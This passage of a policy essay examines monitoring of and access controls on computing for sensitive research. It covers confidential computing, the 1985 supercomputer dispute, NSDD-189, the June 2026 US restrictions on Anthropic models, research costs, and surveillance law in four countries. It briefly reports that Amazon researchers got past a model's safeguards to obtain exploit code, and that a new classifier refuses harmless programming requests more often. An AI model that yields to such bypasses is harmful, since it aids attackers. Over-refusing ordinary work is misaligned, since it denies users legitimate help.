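By itself, running a computation in a protected area makes monitoring harder, because the provider can still see how many chips a user is using but not what the chips are doing. The overseer could recover some of that information by placing a checking program in the protected area. The user would approve the program in advance, and it would send out only a yes or no.

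*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar approach for governments that want to test each other's AI models. A chip would run only code that both sides had approved, and neither side would see the other's secrets. According to the paper, existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

The virologist no longer has to trust the cloud company's staff, but she and the overseer still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever inspected the checking program. A flaw in the chip could expose her data or let someone fake the signed description.

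Cloud companies already sell confidential computing, but no one has shown that it can support oversight of biological research on a large scale. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* notes that confidential computing adds cost, that many academics lack access to the necessary hardware, and that keeping sensitive data hidden throughout a research project may be impossible.

Another proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would put a separate secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the job the customer declared, without revealing the memory's contents. A tamper-proof enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tried to interfere. The paper estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, but found that the great majority of the verification methods it covered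 still needed years of work.

### Structured transparency

Trask and co-authors' 2020 paper *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* offers a way to combine these techniques. The aim is to let people use information for an agreed purpose without being able to use it for others. The framework has five parts. If an overseer wanted to know whether the university's designs matched any known hazards, they would work as follows:

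- **Input privacy.** The overseer gets an answer without seeing the designs. Confidential computing is one way to do this.
- **Output privacy.** The answer does not reveal the designs indirectly.
- **Input verification.** The overseer can confirm that the university submitted its real designs and did not substitute harmless ones.
- **Output verification.** Both sides can confirm that the agreed program produced the answer.
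- **Flow governance.** Both sides agree on who can change the rules, for example by requiring approval from the university and the overseer.

Output privacy requires a limit on how many questions the overseer can ask. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 20 well-chosen questions can distinguish among 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, possibilities. An overseer who could repeatedly change the list of hazards and rerun the check could gradually work out what the virologist had designed.

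Input verification may be the hardest part for this kind of research. The university could submit every file from its cloud account and leave out a design that someone made on a laptop. A signed record from the chip would show only what ran on that chip.

Trask and colleagues also describe what they call the recursive oversight problem: the people who monitor others must themselves be monitored. Flow governance reduces the need to trust any one organisation but does not remove it, since the organisations that share control could still collude against the university.

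Parts of the framework already work at scale in the secure environments that health researchers use for patient records. Some of these environments publish a log of every job run on real data, so outsiders can see how people are using the data. Nobody has combined all five parts to monitor a large commercial cloud. Goemans and colleagues say the commercial, technical and legal feasibility of cloud-level monitoring still needs detailed study.

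### The privacy objection to customer checks

All these techniques deal with what a customer computes. Customer checks collect information about who the customer is, and critics of the 2024 US proposal argued that this was also a privacy problem. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, makes the fullest version of the argument in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024).

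ITIF's legal argument starts from the Stored Communications Act, which bars companies that offer computing to the public from giving customers' records to the government (U.S. Code, 2010). The exceptions include consent and legal orders, but ITIF thought that routine reports to the Commerce Department did not appear to fit any of them.

It also predicted a conflict with the EU, where officials already worried about American access to Europeans' data. It warned that providers would collect scans of identity documents, which hackers would want to steal. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* made a similar point about large stores of customer data, and added that governments would probably order companies to hand over the data.

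Goemans and colleagues, citing ITIF, write that customer checks have been "deemed incompatible" with privacy rules, but this overstates what ITIF showed. ITIF relied on a ban on giving records to the government, which does not stop a provider from asking for a customer's identity or refusing service. Congress could also create an exception to the ban for reports, which the Commerce Department could not do by itself.

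The Act already lets providers give customer records, but not the contents of files, to anyone outside government. Providers could report to an independent auditor, although a court might object if the auditor passed everything on to officials. They could also ask customers to consent, but this is less reliable in Europe because the GDPR requires people to give consent freely, and a doctoral student who needs the machine to finish her thesis may not have much choice.

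Egan and Heim had replied to the privacy objection the year before. A provider would enforce their very high computing threshold using its billing records and information about how the customer's chips are connected, without needing to look at code or data. The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires little information about the work.

This is a good answer to the fear that providers will read people's research, but a weaker one to the worry about identity documents, because Egan and Heim's full check collects the home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers of a company's owners. Their possible warning signs also include network addresses and large data transfers to certain countries, which reveal more than chip-hours do. The high threshold limits the harm because only a handful of companies would be checked.

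### Testing the reply on biology

The virologist would never come near that threshold. Suppose she runs a finished protein model on one H100 chip for a week and gets 40% of its theoretical speed:

990 trillion operations per second × 0.4 × 604,800 seconds = about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations

This is about 400,000 times below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> and about 400 times below the 2023 threshold for biological models. Using the same program to redesign a toxin would be just as far below both thresholds.

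The reply protects privacy in biology mainly by leaving most biology unmonitored. Lowering the threshold enough to include her would also include anyone who rents one chip for a week, and the metadata would show only that each of them had used a chip. Someone would have to inspect their files to find out which of them was designing a toxin.

An overseer could intrude less by checking biological work where the scientist already has to show it to someone. A DNA supplier has to see a virologist's order to make her protein sequence, so screening the order exposes little beyond what she already shares. The supplier would still have to protect the order from her competitors and delete it when it is no longer needed. Screening would not catch a dangerous design that someone passed on as a file. To find such a file on a rented chip, the chip's provider would have to search the files of many people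 who had done nothing suspicious.

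## What the controls cost researchers

Monitoring reduces innocent scientists' privacy somewhat, but most can carry on working, whereas an access control can stop their work altogether. American universities fought the government over access controls in 1985, when the Pentagon wanted to keep Soviet-bloc scientists off campus supercomputers.

### The contract clause of 1985

In early 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, announced $200 million for supercomputer centres at four universities. Few academics had access to a supercomputer, which cost more than $10 million and could solve in a day problems that took large ordinary computers months or years. The centres would do only unclassified research.

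NSF's contracts barred citizens of the Warsaw Pact countries and China from using the NSF supercomputers. NSF added the clause on its own initiative, knowing that other agencies were drafting a national policy on foreign users, according to Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*. At least 17 supercomputers were already open to American academics, and none excluded foreigners. An Eastern European scientist was using one in Colorado to study comets.

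The universities refused to sign. Allen Sinisgalli, who negotiated for the group of universities behind the Princeton centre, objected that the government had never tried to control a facility that did no classified work. NSF then offered a milder clause requiring each centre to follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. The Princeton group accepted but kept the option of withdrawing. San Diego also accepted, though a private company had negotiated its contract, according to *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985). Cornell and Illinois rejected this clause too, and NSF dropped it for them.

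### The Pentagon's case

Stephen Bryen, who directed the Pentagon's controls on technology exports, thought it made no sense to refuse to sell the Soviet Union a supercomputer and then let Soviet scientists use one in the United States. He said a country that did so had "lost the whole export-control battle in one swoop". He also believed that many visiting scientists were gathering intelligence.

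Sanger (1985) reported in *Curb on Campus Computers* that Soviet scientists had asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the atmospheric disaster that might follow a nuclear war. Donald Goldstein, a Pentagon official, saw an overlap between that model and a study of what a nuclear explosion would do to an American target. He was not sure he wanted to help the Soviets with such a study.

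The State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers since declassified, gives a further reason. Japan was the only other country that made supercomputers. American officials had persuaded it to sell them abroad only if buyers kept out scientists from countries under Western export controls. Japan had also refused about three dozen visa applications on these grounds. The United States had no such rule at home, and officials feared that Japan and West Germany would stop cooperating without one.

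The papers included instructions for officials to treat this arrangement as classified. That made it hard for the universities to answer one of the government's main arguments.

### Three options

A group of officials from across the government met on 12 August 1985 to consider what to do about machines that the government did not own:

| Option | How it would work | Main argument for | Main argument against |
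|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Officials refuse visas or write limits into them | It matches what the US asked of other countries | It stops harmless research and may provoke new limits on American scientists abroad |
| No access, with exceptions | Officials approve particular scientists | It admits people whom both the universities and the government want | Officials have to review each case |
| Monitored access | The centres screen programs and supervise their use | Harmless joint research can continue, and the centres learn more about what the programs do | The centres have to enforce it, and remote users are hard to supervise |

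The officials' analysis supported monitored access, perhaps more than they intended. They seemed to agree that Soviet-bloc scientists were unlikely to do weapons work on an American supercomputer if they thought somebody was watching, so the danger came from unmonitored access. Scientists from these countries had already used American supercomputers for hundreds of hours. Some officials thought this was enough for significant military work, but the papers give no example of anyone doing it.

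A stronger argument against monitored access was diplomatic. If the United States gave these scientists supervised access, it could hardly insist that foreign buyers of its machines shut them out completely.

The officials decided to consult the universities, with "no access" as their opening proposal. The Energy Department and the White House science office were not convinced even about controls on the government's own machines. They said they had received no briefing on the threat and asked the group to wait.

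A rule that covered only universities would also have left a gap. Of the 65 American supercomputers outside the Defense Department, six were at universities and 30 belonged to private owners, two of whom rented time to any customer. A Hollywood studio that used its machine to make graphics for films and commercials also leased it out.

### The universities' answer

Some academics thought the Pentagon's fear was unrealistic. Computing time was scarce, and a Soviet scientist who ran a secret weapons program on an American machine would risk revealing it. The universities also objected to enforcing the rule. In 1982 Stanford had cancelled a visit by a Soviet robotics expert because it refused to enforce the State Department's restrictions on him. Stanford held that the government should not let a man into the country and then expect the university to follow him around.

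The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, was the first such group to take a public position. Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* prints the statement the society's council issued on 3 November 1985. The council accepted that the government could classify information essential to national defence. But it called limits on unclassified university machines "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom" and said universities must be free to choose their students and researchers on academic grounds. It also predicted that the limits would eventually weaken American technology.

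John Connolly, who ran NSF's supercomputing office, tried to find out how many people the policy would affect. He checked the names of 700 lead researchers against State Department computers and found that the policy might exclude two of them (about 0.3%), both Czech. He called it "at most" a 1% problem and thought it was not worth endangering a valuable programme for so few people.

His check left out students and visiting scholars, who were the Pentagon's main concern. Both sides can also cite the small number. Few scientists would have lost access, but the government could have excluded them without much damage to American research as a whole. The harm would have fallen almost entirely on the people excluded and their collaborators.

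### A plan to watch everybody

NSF's director, Erich Bloch, proposed monitoring as an alternative to exclusion. In a letter of 27 September 1985 he described what the centres had agreed to do:

- Staff would keep the computers in locked rooms and watch them around the clock.
- Every user would need an identification number and password.
- The centres would give NSF a list of all users, which intelligence agencies could see.
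- The computers would record each user's time by the millisecond, and the project's leader and NSF would receive reports.

Soviet-bloc students could have small amounts of computer time for coursework under a professor's supervision. Bloch expected colleagues to notice anyone who used more time than their research seemed to need.

Under this plan the Czech scientists could have stayed, but thousands of other researchers would have been on a list that intelligence agencies could access. The monitoring also could not have shown what a calculation was for, a limitation shared by later systems based on computing time.

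Even so, Bloch had a good answer to Bryen. A centre can end a visitor's access by closing their account, whereas a seller has no such control over a machine after selling it. Egan and Heim pointed out the same advantage for rented chips almost 40 years later.

The government seems to have got most of what it wanted. In February 1986 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Big Brother Wins Another* reported that the government had "apparently won" and would place stringent restrictions on Soviet-bloc scholars at the centres, which now numbered five. The editorial did not set out the final terms. It argued that the government should refuse a visa to anyone it considered dangerous, and not involve the universities.

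### What NSDD-189 protects

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on 21 September 1985. Under the directive, fundamental research should stay unrestricted unless the government classifies it, a principle American universities still rely on. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. This excludes work that a company would normally keep secret, such as the design of a product.

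The rule applies to federally funded work at universities and laboratories. An agency that wants to control the information has to classify it. Otherwise, it may not restrict the "conduct or reporting" of the research, except where a statute allows it. Suppose the virologist has a federal grant to study how influenza evades antibodies. Her funder could classify the work if it judged it too sensitive, but it could not forbid her to publish unclassified work.

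It is less clear whether the directive protects her use of a computer. The word "conduct" suggests it might, since a scientist who cannot use the machine cannot do the research. But the rest of the directive is about information, and its title refers to the transfer of "scientific, technical and engineering information". The directive also leaves existing laws in place, including the export-control laws that the supercomputer policy was partly based on.

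The timing also supports the narrower reading. Officials were still discussing how to keep Soviet-bloc scientists off university supercomputers in December 1985, almost three months after Reagan signed the directive. They would have had little left to discuss if they had thought the directive protected access to the machines.

NSDD-189 mainly protects the results of a project, and today's export rules make a similar distinction. They exempt technology and software that result from fundamental research, if the researcher intends to publish them, but not controlled technology or software supplied to the researcher for the work. A foreign member of the virologist's group could therefore read everything she published and still need a licence to receive a controlled program that she had used.

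No president appears to have withdrawn the directive. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in effect, and the Defense Department told its staff to follow it in 2010. But because it is an instruction from a president to federal agencies, a later president can change it, and a scientist probably could not enforce it in court.

Some recent decisions are hard to reconcile with NSDD-189. According to a summary of Science's *U.S. researchers face new restrictions on publishing with foreign collaborators* (2026), parts of the National Institutes of Health have privately told grant holders to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, even if all the work took place in the United States. Unless a statute requires it, this looks like the kind of restriction on reporting that the directive rules out. NASA has reportedly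 told some researchers that papers written with colleagues in China may have broken its rules. NASA has a better legal basis, because Congress has restricted its cooperation with China since 2011.

### The restrictions of June 2026

The directive did not help scientists who lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on computer security.

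| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign national to use them, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
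| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the limits were necessary, according to News Times (2026). The limits covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had to comply immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut out Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

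The 1985 clause applied to citizens of a few hostile countries, whereas the June 2026 order covered every foreigner. More than half of the doctoral students in American engineering departments in 1985 came from abroad, according to studies Sanger cited. A rule like the 2026 order would have excluded them all, including the Canadians and the British.

The order also came with much less preparation. Officials in 1985 spent months comparing options and agreed to consult universities. In 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

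The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested older and weaker models and found that several could identify the same flaws and all could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, also saw no factual basis for the order. He told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw one, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

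In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, Peter Swire, a former White House adviser who teaches at Georgia Tech, argued that the government had wanted to stop Americans from using the models too and had used export controls because they were available.

It is legally unsettled whether export rules cover the use of a model over the internet, according to IAPS and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

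OpenAI limited the release of GPT‑5.6 Sol without being ordered to. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. It adds that this should not become the normal way to release a model. AsiaOne went further, reporting that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use it.

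A White House official disputed that the government had approved anything, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that companies decide when and how widely to release their models and that government testing is voluntary. Both accounts could be true. But two weeks earlier the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw a product, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat a request as purely optional.

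### How researchers were affected

Computer-security researchers had the most immediate complaint, because a model that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders find and repair them. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used an earlier version of Mythos to find 271 flaws and fixed them in one release. This is good evidence that such models help defenders, but nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired during the shutdown.

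The loss was probably modest for most scientists. Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release, so few projects could have come to depend on it, and the outage lasted 19 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited release, and people could use the previous version while they waited.

Some effects of the dispute outlasted the export controls. To satisfy the government's concern, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A less capable model answers the blocked requests, so scientists who write simulation software may still notice the difference.

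Companies that used the models in their own products also had to find every program that might call the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that an automated system could send a foreign employee's work to a restricted model without the employee knowing. A university with an AI service for its staff would face the same problem and might have to record every user's nationality, which many universities would find as objectionable as the 1985 clause.

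The terms on which Mythos 5 returned partly avoided this. The letter that eased the controls, quoted by Tech Policy Press, let organisations on an approved list give their foreign employees access. Independent researchers and those at universities not on the list gained nothing from the change.

Before the government acted, Anthropic had already angered some researchers by limiting how far Fable 5 would help with AI research. Critics accused it of not telling users. Nathan Lambert, who works on AI models that anyone can download, told Fortune (2026) that the company had withdrawn his access to advanced tools "in an under the table fashion". The company soon changed course. Private companies, like governments, can cut off scientists' access, and NSDD-189 does not apply to Anthropic.

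### What the evidence on costs shows

The 1982 National Academies committee that favoured openness over secrecy also tried to find out what secrecy cost, but could not. In *Improving the Current System*, a chapter of its report, the committee found that federal agencies had kept poor records of how often controls were justified and that no agency was responsible for collecting data on their costs. It recommended that a White House office collect that data.

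Most evidence on how computing controls burden researchers still comes from individual cases, and it is stronger for some kinds of burden than for others.

The length of a ban, such as the one in June 2026, is easy to measure, but its effect on research is not. Two weeks without a model may not matter to a five-year project, or may take away a doctoral student's last chance to finish an experiment. No published figure shows how much research time access controls on computing take up. According to the 1982 committee, delays and refusals occurred partly because agencies lacked staff who could judge the science, and officials who are unsure find it safest to refuse.

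In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health barred scientists in China and five other countries from 21 biomedical databases on subjects such as cancer and genetic variation. This also halted projects in which American scientists were using the data with colleagues in those countries, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other 'countries of concern' barred* (2025). A count of halted projects would miss the collaborations that researchers never started because they expected a refusal.

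**Excluded countries.** Russian scientists have lost access to most foreign databases, digital libraries and scientific cloud services since March 2022, according to figures from Russia's science ministry in The Moscow Times (2024). A Russian-born researcher in Sweden told the newspaper that this endangered the study of ancient viruses in thawing permafrost, which could threaten people everywhere. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, scientists also lost grants, visas and conference invitations, so it would be very difficult to work out how much of the damage came from losing the computing.

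Most of what Anthropic reported in September 2026 was civilian science, so regional bans on AI models probably also stop mainly harmless work. Whether that loss is justified depends on how much harm the rest of the work could do, which nobody has measured either.

Small colleges and independent researchers may struggle to meet the conditions of trusted access programmes. About 20 customers received GPT-5.6 in June 2026, and OpenAI did not name them. There are no published figures on how many researchers applied to such programmes and were rejected, or did not apply because they expected rejection. Without those figures, nobody can say how much the programmes favour well-known institutions.

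**Avoidance of sensitive topics.** Scientists may also give up on a subject or a tool because they expect trouble. Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* quotes a researcher on genomic AI models who would not even try to use Fable 5. This is a single case, and the researcher may have lost little, since other tools exist. No one has reliably measured how many scientists have changed what they study because of controls on computing, which is especially hard to do because a scientist who drops an idea rarely leaves a record of it.

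A study in laboratory biology suggests how the effects of controls on researchers could be measured. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on who could handle dangerous pathogens. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues compared research papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the change, and used papers on a less strictly controlled bacterium as a baseline. They reported in 2010 that the number of papers and authors had grown, probably because the government was spending much more on these subjects. But authors left the field faster than before, and the cost per paper rose two- to fivefold.

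Some of that increase may have come from new laboratories that had not yet published much, rather than from the rules. Controls on computing may also cost less, since nobody has to build a secure laboratory to run a protein model. Researchers could still make a similar comparison by counting papers from groups that lost access to a model or dataset and from similar groups that kept it. For that, the companies and agencies that run the access programmes would have to publish who applied and what they decided.

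### Claims to a freedom to compute

Some critics argue that the government should have to justify such controls to a judge, however much they burden researchers. The best-known American case began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In the early 1990s American export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his program.

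Bernstein sued in 1995. His lawyers argued that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a way of expressing ideas, so requiring a licence amounted to requiring government permission to speak. A federal district court agreed, and two of the three judges on an appeals court panel did too in May 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States*. The two judges objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and offered no prompt review by a court.

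The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favor a few months later so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, and the larger group never decided it. A court dismissed the rest of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. In 2000, though, a different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

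These cases help a scientist who wants to publish a program much more than one who wants to run it. The *Bernstein* panel stressed that its decision was narrow and did not treat all software as expression. The virologist could cite the decision if an official stopped her from posting the code of a protein-design tool. If the official instead stopped her from renting the chips to run the tool, she would have to make the much harder argument that a calculation is a form of speech.

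The June 2026 order falls between the two. People use Fable 5 by writing to it and reading its answers, which looks more like speech than a simulation of air flow does. A user could argue that the government was restricting the right to receive information. The government would probably answer that it was controlling a tool because of what it could do, not because of any idea it expressed. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, so it did not have to defend that position for long.

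Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, seeks to protect people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. It ties this ability to the rights to property and free expression. Any government restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. American courts use a similar test for the most serious limits on constitutional rights, and governments often fail it.

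The Act's test could make a difference if Montana tried to limit computing. For example, a state rule requiring a permit for every privately owned cluster of eight chips would cover a lot of harmless science, and the state would have to explain why a narrower rule would not work. A rule aimed at people who use the chips to design nerve agents would be much easier to defend, partly because the Act protects only lawful purposes.

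But most of the controls that affect researchers do not come from state governments. Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, so the Act could not have stopped the June 2026 order or the November rule on remote access to chips. The Act would give a virologist in Montana strong protection against a state official who wanted to take away her own computer, but it does not require private companies to accept customers, so it would not protect her if a cloud company closed her account.

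## How open and closed societies differ

If a state official took a Montana virologist's computer, she could sue, and a judge would hear the case. In China or Russia she could not count on that, especially if the official worked for a security service. The American, European, Chinese and Russian legal systems differ less on who may look at her work, since agencies in all four can obtain records from the companies that run computers.

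| Question | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may watch? | Providers, police, intelligence agencies | Providers, national police and intelligence services | Providers, police, state security agencies | Providers, and security services with their own connection to the network |
| Under what law? | Stored Communications Act; Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | GDPR; E-Evidence Regulation; national intelligence laws | Cybersecurity Law; National Intelligence Law; Data Security Law | Law on Communications; Law on Operational-Search Activities |
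| What is exempt from the usual rules? | Classified work; companies reviewing their own logs | National security; the AI Act also exempts military AI and models made only for research | State secrets and military data | State secrets |
| Do users learn of it? | Sometimes, unless a gag order prevents it | Often for police requests, after a delay; less often for intelligence work | Not if secrecy rules apply or notice would hinder officials | Rarely, unless prosecutors use the material in court |
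| Can they contest it? | In court, if they can show it affected them | In national courts and the EU's Court of Justice | By complaint to a higher authority; courts seldom review security work | In court, but they must first prove it happened |
| Can outsiders inspect? | In part: Congress, a special court, the press | In part: data-protection authorities, courts, parliaments, the press | No independent body can | No independent body can |

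The American and European rights depend on somebody finding out about the surveillance. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not prove they had been watched. Four months later Edward Snowden, a government contractor, leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that this was unlawful, and Congress ended the programme. Snowden faces espionage charges in the United States and lives in Russia.

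In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep metadata on all their customers. But the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so EU law protects a scientist in Germany much better against the police than against an intelligence service.

### Renting a computer in China

A virologist in Guangzhou who wants to rent chips from a Chinese cloud company must first prove her identity. China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires real-name registration for internet access and many online services, and makes network operators keep logs for at least six months. In the United States, a 2024 proposal would have required identity checks only for foreign cloud customers, and it never took effect.

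In China, a company that provides computing services must help state security officers if they want to know what a researcher is computing. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep secret what they know about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires cooperation when officers collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. Officers must follow strict approval procedures, but the law doesn't require approval from a judge.

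Lawyers disagree about how far the duty to assist goes, because the intelligence law also requires cooperation to be lawful. A company could argue that a request went too far, but in practice no independent court would settle the dispute, so the narrower reading offers little protection.

The virologist might never hear about the request. China's 2021 privacy law generally requires state bodies to tell people when they handle their data, but not when secrecy rules apply or when telling them would interfere with official duties. She could complain to a higher authority about officers who exceeded their powers. Chinese citizens also sue government agencies, and some win, but the courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and under the Data Security Law, decisions from national-security reviews of data handling are final.

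She could also seek time at a national supercomputing centre, such as the one in Guangzhou. These centres serve universities, government bodies and companies. The United States put the centres in Guangzhou, Tianjin and Changsha on its Entity List in 2015, linking them to nuclear weapons work, and added four more in 2021.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether those listings were fair. The US Energy Department and Europe's EuroHPC partnership publish the names of many projects that receive large amounts of computing time. Chinese centres publicise some scientific results, but China has stopped entering its fastest machines in the international TOP500 ranking. Foreigners learned about one of them partly because scientists who had used it won an international prize in 2021. The American machines that simulate nuclear weapons are no easier to inspect, although the government announces their speed.

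### Sending data abroad

China also controls the export of human genetic material and data. Under regulations in force since July 2019, foreign organisations may not collect human genetic material in China or send it abroad themselves. A Chinese hospital that wants to share genetic data with a foreign partner must report this to the government and deposit a copy. Rules from 2023 require a security review before the data are shared if they include genome sequences from more than 500 people.

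The United States now has a similar rule with a lower threshold. Since April 2025 the Justice Department has barred Americans from giving China, Russia and four other countries access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans, with exceptions that include federally funded research. A set of 200 genomes would exceed the American limit but be too small to trigger the Chinese review. But the American rule applies only to six countries, while the Chinese rule applies to foreigners in general.

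Other scientific data are subject to looser rules. Under measures issued in 2018, a scientist who publishes abroad and must submit data from government-funded work to the journal has to give the data to her own institution first. The institution can then object before the data go abroad. It would also learn of a dangerous result, provided someone there checked the data for one.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

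On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. Five others concern biomedicine.

CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation of the previous version, shows that the list has two parts. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and need a licence to export restricted ones. The draft would add 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a state media report, the prohibited additions include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence.

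The Chinese draft treats moving a model abroad differently from letting foreigners use it remotely. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a model containing restricted technology in a data centre in Singapore, but not to let a Singaporean scientist use the model through a programming interface while it stayed in China. The American order of June 2026 was less permissive on this point. It made no such distinction and cut off foreigners who only used Anthropic's models over the internet.

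AsiaOne reports that the controls also exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. They would therefore not cover the many capable models whose weights Chinese companies have already published.

China's commerce ministry presents the change as routine and not aimed at any country (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). But companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day the draft came out (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). The American remote-access rule of November 2026 also took effect before its public comment period ended. But Chinese companies have much less chance than American ones of getting a court to overturn such a rule.

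### Russia's direct connection

An American cloud company that receives a court order retrieves the records itself, so it has a chance to object before handing them over. Under a system known by its Russian initials, SORM, Russian communications companies must install equipment that gives the Federal Security Service (FSB) direct access to their networks.

Russian law requires a court order before officers intercept someone's communications, but they do not have to show it to the telecom company. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that this arrangement let the security services bypass the courts. Russian rules also barred the equipment from recording interceptions, so supervisors could not discover unauthorised ones. People whose communications were intercepted were not told, and without proof they had little hope of challenging the interception.

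The controls have since spread. Amendments in 2016 required telecoms companies to store the content of communications for up to six months and metadata for three years. A 2023 law required hosting companies, which rent out servers, to join a state register, identify their customers and support interception.

If the virologist sent encrypted files to a rented Russian computer, an officer watching the network would see when she connected and how much data she sent. To see her protein designs, the officer would need the encryption key or access to the machine.

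The European Court of Human Rights has ruled against open societies too. In 2021 it found that Sweden's bulk interception of communications lacked adequate safeguards. Sweden is still bound by the court's rulings. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

### Controlling individuals

Closed societies may have some advantage in controlling dangerous research by private individuals and small groups, because they can watch more people and need less evidence to stop them. In Japan, an open society, the religious group Aum Shinrikyo built its own plant for making the nerve agent sarin and killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Police had been slow to investigate, partly because Japan protected religious organisations. A private sect probably could not have built such a plant in the Soviet Union.

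A heavily policed state can still miss a scientist who breaks the rules, even when it has ample power to punish him. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had spent about two years assembling a team and recruiting couples, and had used forged ethics documents. The Chinese authorities investigated after an American magazine had exposed the project, and a court sent him to prison for three years.

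A fair comparison would require counting failures in both kinds of society, but closed societies hide theirs. A low number of known incidents in a closed society could mean that its controls work or that people are forbidden to report incidents.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The claim is much weaker when the state runs the dangerous research. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history of chemical and biological arms control, describes the pressure he faced at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its own programme.

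Much of the Soviet Union's biological weapons work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked civilian. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* calls the country a "biowarfare superpower" in the last years of the Cold War. It also credits Soviet anthrax research with vaccines that protected cattle and people, so the institutes could point to real civilian benefits.

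In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Workers there had already complained about airborne spores, clogged filters and neglected maintenance, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Senior officers learned of the accident, but secrecy kept the information from the city's officials and the Defence Ministry in Moscow, who could have acted on it.

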